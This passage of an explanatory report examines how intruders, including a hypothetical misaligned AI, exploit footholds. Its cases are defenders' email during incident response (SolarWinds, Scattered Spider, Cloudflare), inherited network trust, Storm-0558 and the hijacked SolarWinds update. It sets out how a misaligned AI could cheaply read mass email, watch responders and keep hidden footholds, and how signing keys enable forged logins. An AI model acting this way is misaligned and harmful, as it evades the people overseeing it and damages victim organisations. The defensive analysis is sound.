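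The saving is largest for an intruder with access to many computers. If a misaligned AI could read the mail on 10,000 office laptops, with 1,500 messages on each, it would have 15 million messages. At one message a minute, people would need 250,000 hours to read them, which is more than a century of full-time work for one person. A human group would therefore have to ignore most of the laptops or guess which ones mattered. At the 2024 price, a model could read all the messages for about $75,000. The AI could then look for the few employees who administer a cloud account, work near a lab's model weights or exchange files with a utility's control engineers, and ignore the other laptops.

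## Intruders who read the defenders' email

The security team's email is some of the most useful mail an intruder can read. When team members discover an intruder, they often tell their colleagues by email or office chat. An intruder who can read those messages may learn of the discovery as soon as the rest of the team does.

Incident response begins with such a discovery. The organisation finds out what the intruder has reached, removes the intruder and restores its systems. According to NIST's current guide to the subject, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), this usually took a day or two in the past because most incidents were small and well defined. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so an intruder has much longer to follow the responders' messages.

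### What the messages give away at each step

Guides divide the response to a serious intrusion in different ways, but it has five main steps. Suppose an intruder at the outage-planning company has footholds on the salesperson's laptop, the engineer's laptop and an old test server, and can also read the systems administrator's email.

1. Detect. A monitoring program reports that the salesperson's laptop connected to a server at three in the morning, and an analyst emails the administrator to ask who was working then. The intruder learns that somebody is suspicious.
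2. Scope. The team works out which machines and accounts the intruder has reached, and sends round a list with the two laptops on it. The intruder learns that nobody has found the test server.
3. Plan. The team decides which machines to rebuild, which passwords to change and when to start. The intruder learns that the work will begin at six on Saturday morning.
4. Evict. The team carries out the plan and reports each finished task by email. The intruder can see which passwords still work.
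5. Watch. The team looks for signs that the intruder is still there or has come back. The intruder learns what would set off an alert and when the team means to close the case.

The list of compromised machines is probably the most valuable of these messages. A warning only gives the intruder a reason to be careful, but with the list the intruder can see which foothold is safe to keep. The intruder could leave the test server alone while the company cleans the two laptops, then come back through the server a month after the team has closed the case.

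An intruder who learns only that they have been detected can still act on it. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory with the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists some likely reactions: hiding traces, switching to other stolen credentials, creating new ones or setting off ransomware. The advisory therefore warns against blocking the intruder's servers or resetting passwords too early. An intruder whose servers are blocked can cheaply switch to new ones, and the defenders can then no longer see the traffic. The advisory also lists discussing the response on the affected network as a common mistake.

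Responders' messages help an intruder only if the intruder gets access to them, reads them and acts differently as a result. Public reports often establish that intruders had access and sometimes that they read the messages, but hardly ever that they changed their behaviour.

### Access to the mailboxes of threat hunters

The SolarWinds intruders could forge the assertions that mail services accept as proof of login. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, an alert first issued on 17 December 2020, reports that the agency had seen adversaries targeting the email accounts of key staff, including IT and incident response personnel. The alert does not say how many accounts were involved or whose they were, and "targeting" leaves open whether the intruders read any email.

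Three months later, Suderman (2021), in *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails*, an Associated Press investigation, reported that the intruders had gained access to the email accounts of Chad Wolf, then acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security, and of members of its cybersecurity staff whose jobs included hunting for threats from foreign countries. Levine and Barr (2021), in *SolarWinds cyberhack gained access to then-acting DHS chief's emails*, cited three sources in reporting for ABC News that the intrusion affected dozens of other officials in the department. The department acknowledged only that the intruders had targeted a "small number" of employees' accounts. Both descriptions could be accurate because the department is so large.

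CISA is part of Homeland Security and was helping the rest of the government respond. One former official told ABC that the accounts of CISA's own leaders may have been compromised. If so, the intruders might have been able to read about the response at many agencies from a few mailboxes. The only source for this is that former official, who said only that it may have happened.

Suderman writes that the intelligence value of the access is not publicly known. It would depend partly on the dates of the access, which neither news report gives. Emails from before the discovery in December 2020 could have shown the intruders what the threat hunters were looking for, but not how the government would respond to an intrusion it had not yet noticed. In the days after the discovery, Wolf and other top officials used new, wiped phones and the encrypted messaging service Signal, so the intruders may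 have missed much of the most useful conversation.

### Criminals on the response call

The evidence that intruders read such messages is better for Scattered Spider, a criminal group that steals data from large companies for extortion and sometimes encrypts their systems. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with CISA and agencies in Canada, Australia and the UK, draws on the bureau's investigations. It reports that the group's members often search the victim's email, Slack and Microsoft Teams for mentions of the intrusion or the response to it. They also frequently join the calls on which the victim's staff discuss the response.

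The agencies kept this passage when they updated the advisory in July 2025. To get onto the calls, the group sometimes creates new identities in the victim's systems. It also creates fake social media profiles for them, so an employee who looked up an unfamiliar name would find what seemed to be a real person.

Joining a call is risky because somebody may ask who the extra participant is, so the group presumably wouldn't do it often unless it found the information useful. The FBI and its partners say the group "likely" joins calls to find out how security teams are hunting it and to develop new ways in. They do not describe a specific case in which something said on a call led the group to change course. They also note that the group often changes its methods to avoid detection, so some of the changes that followed a call would probably have happened anyway.

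### The pages an intruder opened at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has published an unusually exact record of what an intruder read. The material was in its internal wiki and ticket database, where staff record faults and tasks, rather than in email. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, traces the intrusion to credentials stolen in October 2023 from Okta, Cloudflare's identity provider. Cloudflare meant to replace all of them but missed four, which it wrongly believed were unused.

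The intruder got into Cloudflare's wiki and ticket database on 15 November and opened 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of more than two million tickets, evidently choosing them carefully. The tickets covered the replacement of secrets, ways around multi-factor authentication and the company's response to the Okta theft. Those on the Okta theft might have shown which stolen credentials Cloudflare believed it had dealt with.

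On 16 November, the day the intruder began looking through this material, they also created a spare account that looked like an ordinary employee's and would have kept working if Cloudflare had shut off the stolen one. This could have been a reaction to the tickets about replacing secrets, but intruders often set up spare access anyway, and Prince and colleagues do not connect the two events. Cloudflare did not detect the intruder until 23 November, so the tickets were about its response to the earlier theft, not a hunt for this intruder.

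| | Did intruders have access to defenders' messages or records? | Did they read them? | Did they change their behaviour because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and response staff in the SolarWinds case | CISA saw attempts on their mail | Not public | Not public |
| Homeland Security | Yes, according to AP's and ABC's sources | Not public | Not public |
| Scattered Spider's victims | Yes | Yes, and the group joined calls | Likely, according to the FBI, but without a described case |
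| Cloudflare | Yes, to tickets and wiki pages | Yes | No evidence |

When Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft's email, it first looked for information about itself. Microsoft has not linked any of the group's later moves to what the group learned about itself, so this intrusion belongs in the same category as Cloudflare's.

The last column is hard to fill because an investigator would need a record of the intruder opening a particular message, followed by a change in behaviour that the message explains better than anything else. Often there is no such record. CISA says that, under some licence levels, Microsoft 365 did not log the kind of mail access that the SolarWinds intruders used. The change in behaviour is also hard to interpret. According to CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), advanced intruders may switch to new servers when defenders detect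 them, and an intruder can learn as much from a blocked connection as from an email. The lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that reading responders' mail doesn't help, but public reports don't show how often it has helped an intruder avoid eviction.

### Planning where the intruder can't listen

CISA did not wait for proof. Its SolarWinds alert told organisations to treat their findings and planned fixes as very sensitive and to use out-of-band communication, which means talking over a channel that does not depend on the compromised network. The alert asks for a security plan with four parts:

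- guidance on out-of-band communication for staff and leaders
- an outline of the "normal business" that people may still do on the suspect network
- a call tree, which sets out who phones whom and who makes decisions
- arrangements for dealing with outsiders and the press.

If the security team's email suddenly fell silent, an intruder who had been reading it would guess that the important discussion had moved elsewhere. Continuing to send routine messages about software licences and holiday rotas helps to hide the move.

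The plan also has to stay within a small group. At the outage-planning company, the administrator and two analysts might know the date of the eviction, while the salesperson would be told only that day that the laptop needed replacing. Senior managers have to be in the group because they must approve the eviction, which will interrupt the business. Their mailboxes also attract intruders for other reasons, as the acting secretary's did, so they need the separate channel as much as the analysts do.

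Evicting the intruders works best as one operation. CISA wrote *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) for agencies where the SolarWinds intruders had carried out follow-on intrusions. It warns that cleaning single machines or accounts will probably not be enough if an intruder has administrator credentials. Its first step is to cut the whole network off from the internet. Staff then remove known malware, rebuild machines, change passwords and keys throughout the organisation and restart every computer. While the network is disconnected, an intruder who notices the eviction can't use a spare password to get back in before staff change it.

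CISA wants agencies to check that they have finished every task, and to tell their leaders what risk remains, before they reconnect. Tightening control of administrators' accounts then takes another 60 days. Alder, the editor of The HIPAA Journal, quotes CISA as saying that agencies should stay alert after that because the intruders had shown "extreme patience". In its December alert, CISA told organisations to assume a compromise if the malicious SolarWinds software had suddenly stopped communicating before 14 December 2020 without any action on their part.

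An intruder's interest in the defenders can also give the intruder away. CISA gives the example of a human resources account opening the database of cyber threats, which nobody in that department is likely to need. In its playbooks, the agency suggests planting false data and fake accounts that no employee has reason to touch. A false incident ticket could serve the same purpose, since an intruder searching for news of the investigation would probably open it.

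### What secrecy costs

An intruder can keep working while the defenders quietly map the intrusion. At CircleCI, the intruder copied customers' keys three days after the first signs of reconnaissance. A team that spent a week mapping such an intrusion in secret could lose the data it was trying to protect. As a compromise, the joint advisory of 2020 suggests reducing the affected accounts' permissions without shutting them off, so that the intruder can do less but may not notice.

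Secrecy also slows the investigation. Phone calls take longer than a message to a whole department, and the one engineer who remembers what an old server does may not have been told about the intrusion. Finding out which systems are affected can be slow even without secrecy. Suderman reports that the Federal Aviation Administration, hampered by outdated technology, struggled for weeks to determine how many of its servers ran SolarWinds software.

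Evicting the intruders is also disruptive. CISA expected agencies to spend three to five days cut off from the internet. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise*, a note for agency leaders, tells them to give their technical staff all the resources they need. Laptops at employees' homes are especially troublesome because any that are switched off during the eviction miss the changes. CISA suggests keeping such machines in a small, isolated part of the network until somebody has checked them.

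Cloudflare, by contrast, acted at once. An automatic alert went off two minutes after the intruder gave a stolen account administrator rights. The company shut off that account 35 minutes later and the spare account 48 minutes after that. It had not yet found everything, and the intruder's last known activity came the next morning, almost 19 hours after the alert. The intruder had plenty of time to notice and react, but Cloudflare's access controls and hardware keys blocked attempts to reach other systems. An intruder with control of the identity provider could have used those hours to create new accounts.

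Whether to remove an intruder at once or investigate first depends on how far the intruder has got. An intruder with access to one laptop is best removed quickly, before they can read much of the defenders' email. Once the intruder has administrator rights, a hasty attempt at removal may only reveal that the defenders have found them. The team has to choose before it knows how far the intrusion has spread, so it may not know which kind of intruder it has.

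After shutting the intruder out, Cloudflare brought in a much wider group of staff and encouraged everyone on the team to point out systems the intruder might have touched. The clean-up was the company's highest priority for more than a month. Prince and colleagues write that they wanted to stop the intruder from using what the documents revealed to get back in. The company replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It also replaced the equipment in a Brazilian data centre that the intruder had tried and failed to enter, although the manufacturers found nothing wrong with it. Much of this work was needed because of what the intruder had read, whether or not the intruder ever used it.

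### When the separate channel is compromised too

Defenders can switch from office email to phones, but Scattered Spider has also taken over employees' phone numbers. According to the FBI, the group has persuaded mobile companies to transfer an employee's number to a SIM card it holds, so that it receives the employee's calls and text messages. The FBI describes this only as a way to get login codes, but it would also expose a response team that relied on text messages.

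An encrypted messaging app doesn't help on a compromised laptop, because software that controls the machine may be able to read the conversation as its owner does. The Homeland Security officials replaced the devices as well as the messaging service. The outage-planning company would need a few phones or laptops that have never joined its network or run its office software. Separate devices matter most if the intruder came in through a software update, since the responders probably run the same program as everyone else.

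The response team also has to control who joins the new channel. If the administrator emails everybody the link, an intruder in one of their mailboxes gets it too. An intruder could also ask to be added under the name of an invented employee. CISA's playbooks recommend having out-of-band channels ready before any incident, and a team that does this can exchange details in person. The OCC warns that attackers can clone voices, so recognising a colleague's voice is a weaker check than it used to be.

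An intruder who reached many organisations through one software update would be harder to surprise. The first victim to notice would have to warn the program's maker, which would have to warn its other customers. If any of those warnings went to email accounts the intruder could read, it would learn of the discovery while most of its footholds still worked. A misaligned AI could follow the responders' email at hundreds of organisations at once. Reading email would give an intruder this advantage only until the warning became public. CISA's order of 13 December 2020, which told federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected SolarWinds products, was public, so the intruders could read it at the same time as the agencies.

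## Network position and inherited trust

An intruder can copy a laptop's passwords and email and use them anywhere, but part of the laptop's value to the intruder depends on where it is connected. A machine's network position is what it can reach and which systems trust it, apart from any secrets stored on it. A server trusts a machine if it accepts the machine's connections or instructions without requiring more proof.

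Suppose the outage-planning company deletes every saved password, key and session from the salesperson's laptop. A program on the laptop could still connect to the internal database, which doesn't respond to computers outside the office network. If the database lets anyone in the office read it without logging in, the program could read it too. The laptop has this access only because the company trusts every device on its office network.

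### Where the trust comes from

Many company servers have internal addresses, which work only from inside the network. Companies may leave old software or weak passwords on these servers because outsiders can't connect to them. A remote-access link, such as a virtual private network (VPN), connects an employee's laptop at home to the internal network. Once the employee has connected, malware on the laptop can use the link too.

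Device management systems install programs and change settings on all of a company's laptops, so anyone who controls such a system also controls the laptops. Network monitoring programs such as SolarWinds' Orion can have similarly wide access to servers.

Trust between companies can also let an intruder in. A supplier's technicians may have a standing connection to the customer servers they maintain, so the customer's security depends partly on the supplier's laptops. After an acquisition, the buyer gives the new employees access to its network and may let in an intruder who was already on one of their machines.

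Systems sometimes grant trust on a very slight basis. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes a flaw in VMware's ESXi, a program that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. ESXi gave full control to any group of users with a certain name, no matter who had created it. SpecterOps, which tests networks and sells software for mapping routes through them, had seen networks where thousands of ordinary users had an indirect route to that control.

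In a flat network, every machine can connect to every other. Segmentation allows only the connections people need for their work, so a salesperson's laptop might reach the mail server and the customer database but not the test servers or other laptops. Utilities restrict connections between their office and control networks even more strictly. But if an administrator manages the servers from an office laptop, the company has to allow that connection, and an intruder on the laptop can use it.

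### Why administrators' machines are different

An intruder on the salesperson's laptop can misuse one person's access, while an intruder on a machine that manages the identity provider can change everyone's. In the doctoral thesis *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, Ngo (2026) explains Microsoft's reasoning with what the company calls the clean source principle. Anyone who controls something that a system depends on can ultimately control the system, so everything it depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. An identity server is therefore no safer than the laptop used to manage it, even if the server is in a locked room.

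Tiered administration applies this principle to a whole organisation. Microsoft's model for its Active Directory accounts system typically has three tiers:

- Tier 0 contains the systems and accounts that control the directory itself, and so everyone's access.
- Tier 1 contains business servers and the people who manage them.
- Tier 2 contains ordinary users and their computers.

*A practical approach to cyber resiliency* (2023), a software vendor's white paper, also puts administrators' workstations in Tier 0.

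Two rules keep the tiers apart. An account may control machines in its own tier and below, but never above, and nobody may expose a higher tier's credentials on a lower tier's machine. A well-meaning administrator can easily break the second rule. If the systems administrator signs in to the salesperson's laptop with a Tier 0 account to fix a fault, an intruder on the laptop may be able to steal the account's credentials, even though the salesperson has no special rights. Under the tiered model, the administrator would use a separate support account that has no power over the directory.

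Microsoft recommends that administrators use a second computer to keep Tier 0 credentials off their everyday laptops, and it uses a similar arrangement for its own production systems. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), employees reach these systems with dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware tokens, and cannot use email, video meetings or web research there. They do those tasks on the corporate network, which Microsoft considers more exposed.

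These separations tend to weaken over time. The causes Ngo lists include work pressure, forgotten permissions and people with overlapping jobs. SpecterOps has found networks where every ordinary user was a local administrator on every workstation. Nobody noticed, sometimes for years, because the users never used those rights. Many organisations never build the tiers at all. For *The state of hybrid Active Directory cyber resilience*, the software company Quest surveyed 430 of its customers and other Active Directory users. IT staff considered a model that prioritises Tier 0 to be effective but "largely unutilized".

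### How many ordinary accounts have a path to full control

The most quoted figure comes from SpecterOps, which makes the tool used to measure it and sells a commercial version. The tool, BloodHound, maps how control of one account or machine can lead to control of another. In a datasheet for the commercial version, SpecterOps (2025) reports that an average of more than 70% of users have at least one path to Tier 0. In The CyberWire's *From Access to Attack Paths*, the company adds that it has found a path from an ordinary account to critical systems in every network where customers have installed the product. Ngo repeats the 70% figure but did not measure it independently. The numbers presumably describe SpecterOps' customers, whose networks may be less secure than average, since they bought the product, or more secure, since they care about the problem.

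Researchers who were not selling a product have measured two networks. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. The researchers were Microsoft employees testing their own tool. They traced how an intruder could take over a machine, use the accounts of the people logged in there to take over other machines, and repeat the process from each of those. Of 1,000 machines chosen at random, 981 could each lead to more than 1,000 others.

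Much of this exposure came from a few careless permissions. Some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members, and some automatic maintenance tasks used a powerful account to log in to many machines. Dunagan and colleagues calculated from a model of the network that fewer than 80 changes would have cut the 981 to 453. In the same model, ten rounds of changes, which included limiting where powerful accounts could log in, would have left 41.

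Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, found a much less exposed network. Of 1,877 workstations, 78 (about 4%) were one step away from an account with full control of the directory. About 230 of the network's roughly 3,600 machines could lead to such an account by a route of any length. Powell also modelled a Windows feature that protects credentials during remote logins. The feature removed over a third of the one-step routes, but mostly those that began on servers, so the risk from the workstations did not change.

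| | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps | Users with any path to Tier 0 | More than 70% on average |
| Dunagan and colleagues | Machines that could lead to over 1,000 others | 98%, or 4% after modelled changes |
| Powell | Workstations one step from full control | 4% |

These figures are hard to compare. Controlling 1,000 machines is different from controlling the directory, and BloodHound traces more kinds of permission than either study did. Powell also warns that his numbers apply only to the network he studied. A path shows only that permissions allow each step. Both studies assumed that stealing credentials always works, but firewalls and security software may prevent it. Each step may also alert somebody. In one example, Powell assumes a 10% chance of detection per step, which would give an intruder about a 59% chance of getting through five steps unnoticed.

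On Powell's network, an intruder with one random workstation would have had a 4% chance of being one step from full control. With 50 random workstations, the chance that at least one was in that position would have been about 88%. An intruder who came in through an update to a program on every workstation would have started with all 78 workstations that were one step from full control.

In a survey that SpecterOps (2026) commissioned from the research firm Omdia, 35% of organisations said they had fully implemented a product for managing these paths, up from 21% in 2025.

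### Zero trust

Zero-trust design removes the privilege of being inside. An application treats a request from the office like one from a café. Before it lets the salesperson open the customer database, the company's access system checks three things:

1. The identity provider confirms that the salesperson has logged in.
2. The laptop proves that it is a company device and reports its condition, such as whether its software is up to date.
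3. A set of rules determines whether this person, on this device, may use this application.

If all three checks succeed, the salesperson can open the customer database and nothing else. The laptop no longer has a general connection to the office network, so an intruder can't use it to look for forgotten servers.

According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Google overhauled its infrastructure after a 2009 intrusion that also hit dozens of other companies. It introduced zero-trust networks and hardware-backed two-factor login to protect its identity systems.

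The design still relies on trust, but puts it in the device and the identity provider. As with device-bound sessions, an intruder who stays on the salesperson's laptop can get through, because the device's report may show current updates but miss well-hidden malware. The identity provider is as valuable a target as before, and whoever controls the device management system may be able to make an unsafe machine look safe.

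### Three employees on three networks

Suppose the outage-planning company could choose among three network designs. On the flat network, the administrator uses one powerful account for everything, including repairing colleagues' laptops. On the tiered network, the administrator has separate accounts and a dedicated workstation. The zero-trust network checks every request but, to keep the comparison simple, has no tiers. The table lists what an intruder on each person's everyday laptop could reach.

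| | Flat | Tiered | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | Every server and laptop accepts connections; full control is possible if the administrator signs in | Sales systems and perhaps other ordinary laptops | The applications the salesperson uses |
| Engineer | The same, plus the test servers and part of the cloud account | Code and design notes; the test servers only if the engineer breaks the rules | The code store, test systems and part of the cloud account |
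| Administrator | Everything | Email, server lists and recovery plans | Everything, if the administrator works from this laptop |

Zero trust makes the most difference to the salesperson's laptop, which can no longer reach the rest of the network. It does little for the administrator's laptop, because an intruder can use the administrator's real permissions. Tiering protects the administrator best, provided the administrator never bypasses it. Neither design handles the engineer's access well. A key to the cloud account on the engineer's laptop undermines the separation between tiers, and under zero trust the engineer still needs enough access to do the job. A careful company would therefore combine the two designs and give the engineer less standing access.

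### Storm-0558

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a group of intruders that the Cyber Safety Review Board describes as affiliated with China. The Board, a US government body with members from industry, investigated the group's 2023 theft of email. Its report also covers an earlier intrusion that began with an engineer's device.

In April 2020, Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, which specialised in 5G mobile technology. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device, targeting the engineer for expertise in that field. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which worked from the compromised device. The intruders captured an authentication token and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as the engineer. They had access between April and August 2021, and searched internal documents for information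 on how Microsoft managed its cloud and on its identity systems.

The foothold became far more valuable when Microsoft bought the company. If Microsoft's account is right, the intruders originally wanted something else and had the foothold for about a year before using it against Microsoft. An intruder with footholds at many small companies could benefit from such acquisitions without predicting them.

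The Board criticised Microsoft for failing to detect the compromise before letting the laptop connect. It recommended that large companies check the businesses they buy for intruders, and warned that attackers may target a company between the announcement of a sale and its completion. Intruders also attacked the network of another acquired company, Cyberoam, after the firewall maker Sophos bought it in 2014, according to the podcast Darknet Diaries.

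In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The intruders used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the tokens that prove a login, so they did not need a position inside any victim's network. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for organisations' mail too. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had built itself, and Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June.

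An organisation that had carefully checked every laptop would still have been exposed, because its mail system trusted Microsoft's signature. The Cyber Safety Review Board listed ways to limit that dependence. A provider can keep a record of every token it issues and reject any not in the record, as Google does where possible. It can also replace keys often and use a separate key for each customer. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a large outage. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he has since seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security.

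Nobody has publicly established how the group got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation: a signing system crashed in April 2021, the key ended up in the crash file, and staff moved that file from the isolated production network to the corporate one. The compromised engineer's account had access to the file's new location. But Microsoft had never found a crash file containing the key, and it acknowledged this publicly only in March 2024.

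Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key left the protected environment by mistake and that the intruders reached it through the engineer's account. If so, an employee's error let them get the key without entering the production network. The isolation would have blocked access from the laptop but failed to keep the key inside.

The Board found no direct evidence for the link between the two intrusions. Microsoft connects them because the 2021 intrusion is the only other Storm-0558 intrusion it knows of in its network. It no longer has logs that could show the theft. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it. The key was already about five years old when the intruders entered the corporate network through the engineer's account, so someone could have stolen it earlier.

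## SolarWinds and other hijacked updates as precedents

Storm-0558 forged logins with a Microsoft key, but in 2020 a different group forged them with its victims' own keys. That group had got into many of its victims' networks through a single update to Orion, a network monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The US government attributes the intrusion to the SVR, the Russian intelligence service that later read Microsoft's email.

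Thousands of organisations installed the hijacked SolarWinds update, but the intruders went beyond that initial foothold at only about a hundred of them. Few intrusions with so many footholds have such a full public record, so the case is useful for studying what happens between getting footholds and using them.

### The altered update

Nobody has publicly established how the intruders got into SolarWinds. SolarWinds thinks they most likely used an unreported flaw in another company's product, password guessing or a deceptive message to an employee. They had access to the company's development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. Microsoft later found harmless code added to two Orion files from that month.

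The intruders made their change in Orion's build system, the automatic tools that turn the source code programmers write into a finished program. They left the source code itself unchanged, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its own certificate, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine.

The update contained a backdoor called SUNBURST, which gave outsiders a hidden way to send commands to the program. According to Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021), the intruders had a working version at the end of February 2020, and it began reaching customers around late March.

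### The check-in

FireEye, the security company that discovered the altered update, published the first public analysis of it, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). It reports that the backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks after installation, so an administrator who watched the new version closely for its first few days would probably have seen nothing odd.

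The backdoor then sent the internal name of the victim's network and a list of the machine's security products to a server that the intruders controlled. *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor*, by Netresec, a company that makes software for analysing network traffic, describes the three main replies the backdoor could receive.

- Keep waiting. This was the default and meant that the intruders had not yet decided.
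- Stop. The backdoor made no further contact.
- Go ahead. The backdoor asked for the address of another server, from which the intruders could send it commands.

One machine first checked in on 4 July 2020. It received four instructions to wait and, on 7 July, one to stop. By then the intruders knew the name of its network and which security program the machine was running. Either the network did not interest them or the security program deterred them.

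### The choice of victims

Microsoft estimates that the intruders spent about a month choosing victims and preparing for them, and began hands-on work as early as May. Most of the machines it examined showed no significant activity after checking in. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* estimates that about 99.5% of the installed backdoors never got past this stage.

Netresec also worked out whom the intruders had picked. The backdoor checked in by sending requests to look up internet addresses, and researchers had published records of many of these requests. The records contained the internal names of 23 networks where the backdoor had received the order to proceed. These networks included those of the equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Qualys and Palo Alto Networks, and the government of Pima County in Arizona.

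The intruders had little more than a network's name to help them choose targets, and they sometimes misread it. In May 2020 they selected a network called "WincoreWindows", which belonged to a maker of windows and doors in West Virginia. Netresec thinks they had mistaken it for Microsoft. Four weeks later they selected a different network, whose name ended in "msft", an abbreviation that Microsoft uses.

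In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' build system, so later versions of Orion were clean. Microsoft suggests that they had enough interesting targets by then. Continuing would have reached more customers, but every new build would have given somebody at SolarWinds another chance to notice the code.

The amount of human work required probably also limited how many victims the attackers selected. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, described the compromises as "not self-propagating", according to CRN's *Infected SolarWinds Updates Used To Compromise Multiple Organizations*.

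### From the Orion server to the identity system

At the selected victims, the intruders began what investigators call a follow-on intrusion, the hands-on work in a network after the first foothold. They installed a separate program for this work and, according to Microsoft, took care that nothing connected it to Orion. If security staff found the program, they might not suspect the update, and the intruders could keep their access everywhere else.

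FireEye reports that the group preferred to use real credentials and ordinary remote access, and removed its backdoors once it had both. After that, a victim could delete the altered update and still have an intruder in the network.

The intruders next targeted the identity system. According to Microsoft, they used the administrator rights they had gained inside the victim's network to reach an account with full control of the organisation's cloud environment, the certificate with which the organisation signs its login assertions, or both. That certificate usually sits on the server that issues the assertions, where anyone with administrator rights on the server can get it. In some cases Microsoft could not determine how the intruders had obtained it.

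### Why a stolen signing certificate works for every user

An application such as the expenses system relies on the identity provider's assertion that the employee has logged in. It checks the assertion's digital signature to distinguish a real assertion from a forged one.

The identity provider uses a private key to compute a signature from the text of each assertion. The applications hold the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone changes a single character of the assertion, the check fails. A successful check therefore proves that whoever wrote the assertion had the private key. When investigators write of a stolen signing certificate, they mean the intruder also has this private key.

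When the signature passes the check, the application treats this as evidence that a login took place, because only the identity provider is supposed to have the private key. An intruder with a copy of the key can write a statement that the systems administrator logged in a minute ago with a password and a second factor, sign it and send it to the cloud service. The signature will be valid even though nobody logged in. The intruder can forge the same statement about the salesperson or the chief executive.

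A stolen signing certificate gives an intruder far more access than one person's stolen session. According to Microsoft, the intruder can choose the contents and lifetime of a forged assertion and use it with any service, in the office or in the cloud, that trusts the certificate. Changing the administrator's password or issuing a hardware key doesn't help, because the intruder never visits the login page. The forgeries stop only when the organisation replaces the signing key and its applications no longer accept the old one.

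Defenders can catch forged assertions by comparing login records. A real login leaves a record at both the identity provider and the application, while a forged one leaves a record only at the application. CISA told organisations to look for such mismatches and for assertions with unusual lifetimes, such as 24 hours when most organisations allow one hour. But an intruder who knows the usual lifetime can copy it, and the comparison works only if somebody has kept both sets of records.

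### Reading the mail

The intruders used their new access mainly to read email. Microsoft saw them add their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read staff mail, such as archiving programs. This was more durable than forging an assertion for every visit, which would have left a long trail of mismatches. They then connected from time to time to read the mail of selected people, many of them IT and security staff. In the logs, this looked like the application's own activity.

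ChannelE2E's timeline of the affair collects press and government reports of the results. The intruders got into dozens of email accounts at the Treasury and into staff accounts at 27 US Attorneys' offices. Reuters reported in October 2021 that they had obtained information about counter-intelligence investigations, sanctions policy and the response to COVID-19. These are the results of espionage, but in February 2021 the White House had not ruled out that the intruders had also deleted or altered data, and it worried that the same access could be used for disruption.

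FireEye discovered the hijacked update by investigating one of the follow-on intrusions, which was into its own network. ASIS International reports that FireEye's security staff noticed that an employee seemed to have registered another device for logging in, and when they asked him about it, they learned that he had not. FireEye found that an intruder had registered the device and stolen the tools FireEye used to test clients' defences. It traced the earliest compromise to a system connected to Orion and published its findings on 13 December 2020, more than eight months after the update had gone out.

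Thousands of idle backdoors went undetected in that time, until an intrusion at one security company exposed them all. By 15 December, Microsoft and other companies had taken control of the internet address that the backdoors contacted. CISA explained that this disabled any backdoor still waiting for instructions, but did not stop intrusions that had already moved to other servers. An intruder with many footholds therefore risks losing the unused ones each time they pursue another victim.

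### How many victims there were

News reports have often given the number of victims as 18,000. The figure comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 14 December 2020. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, about 33,000 of whom used Orion, and that it told the commission fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version.

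SolarWinds explained five months later that the figure was a count of downloads. Some customers had never installed the update, and others had installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact anyone. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of the address requests that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update.

At a White House briefing on 17 February 2021, Anne Neuberger, the US deputy national security adviser, said the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021). She added that investigators might find more victims, partly because many of those already known were technology companies whose products could lead to further intrusions.

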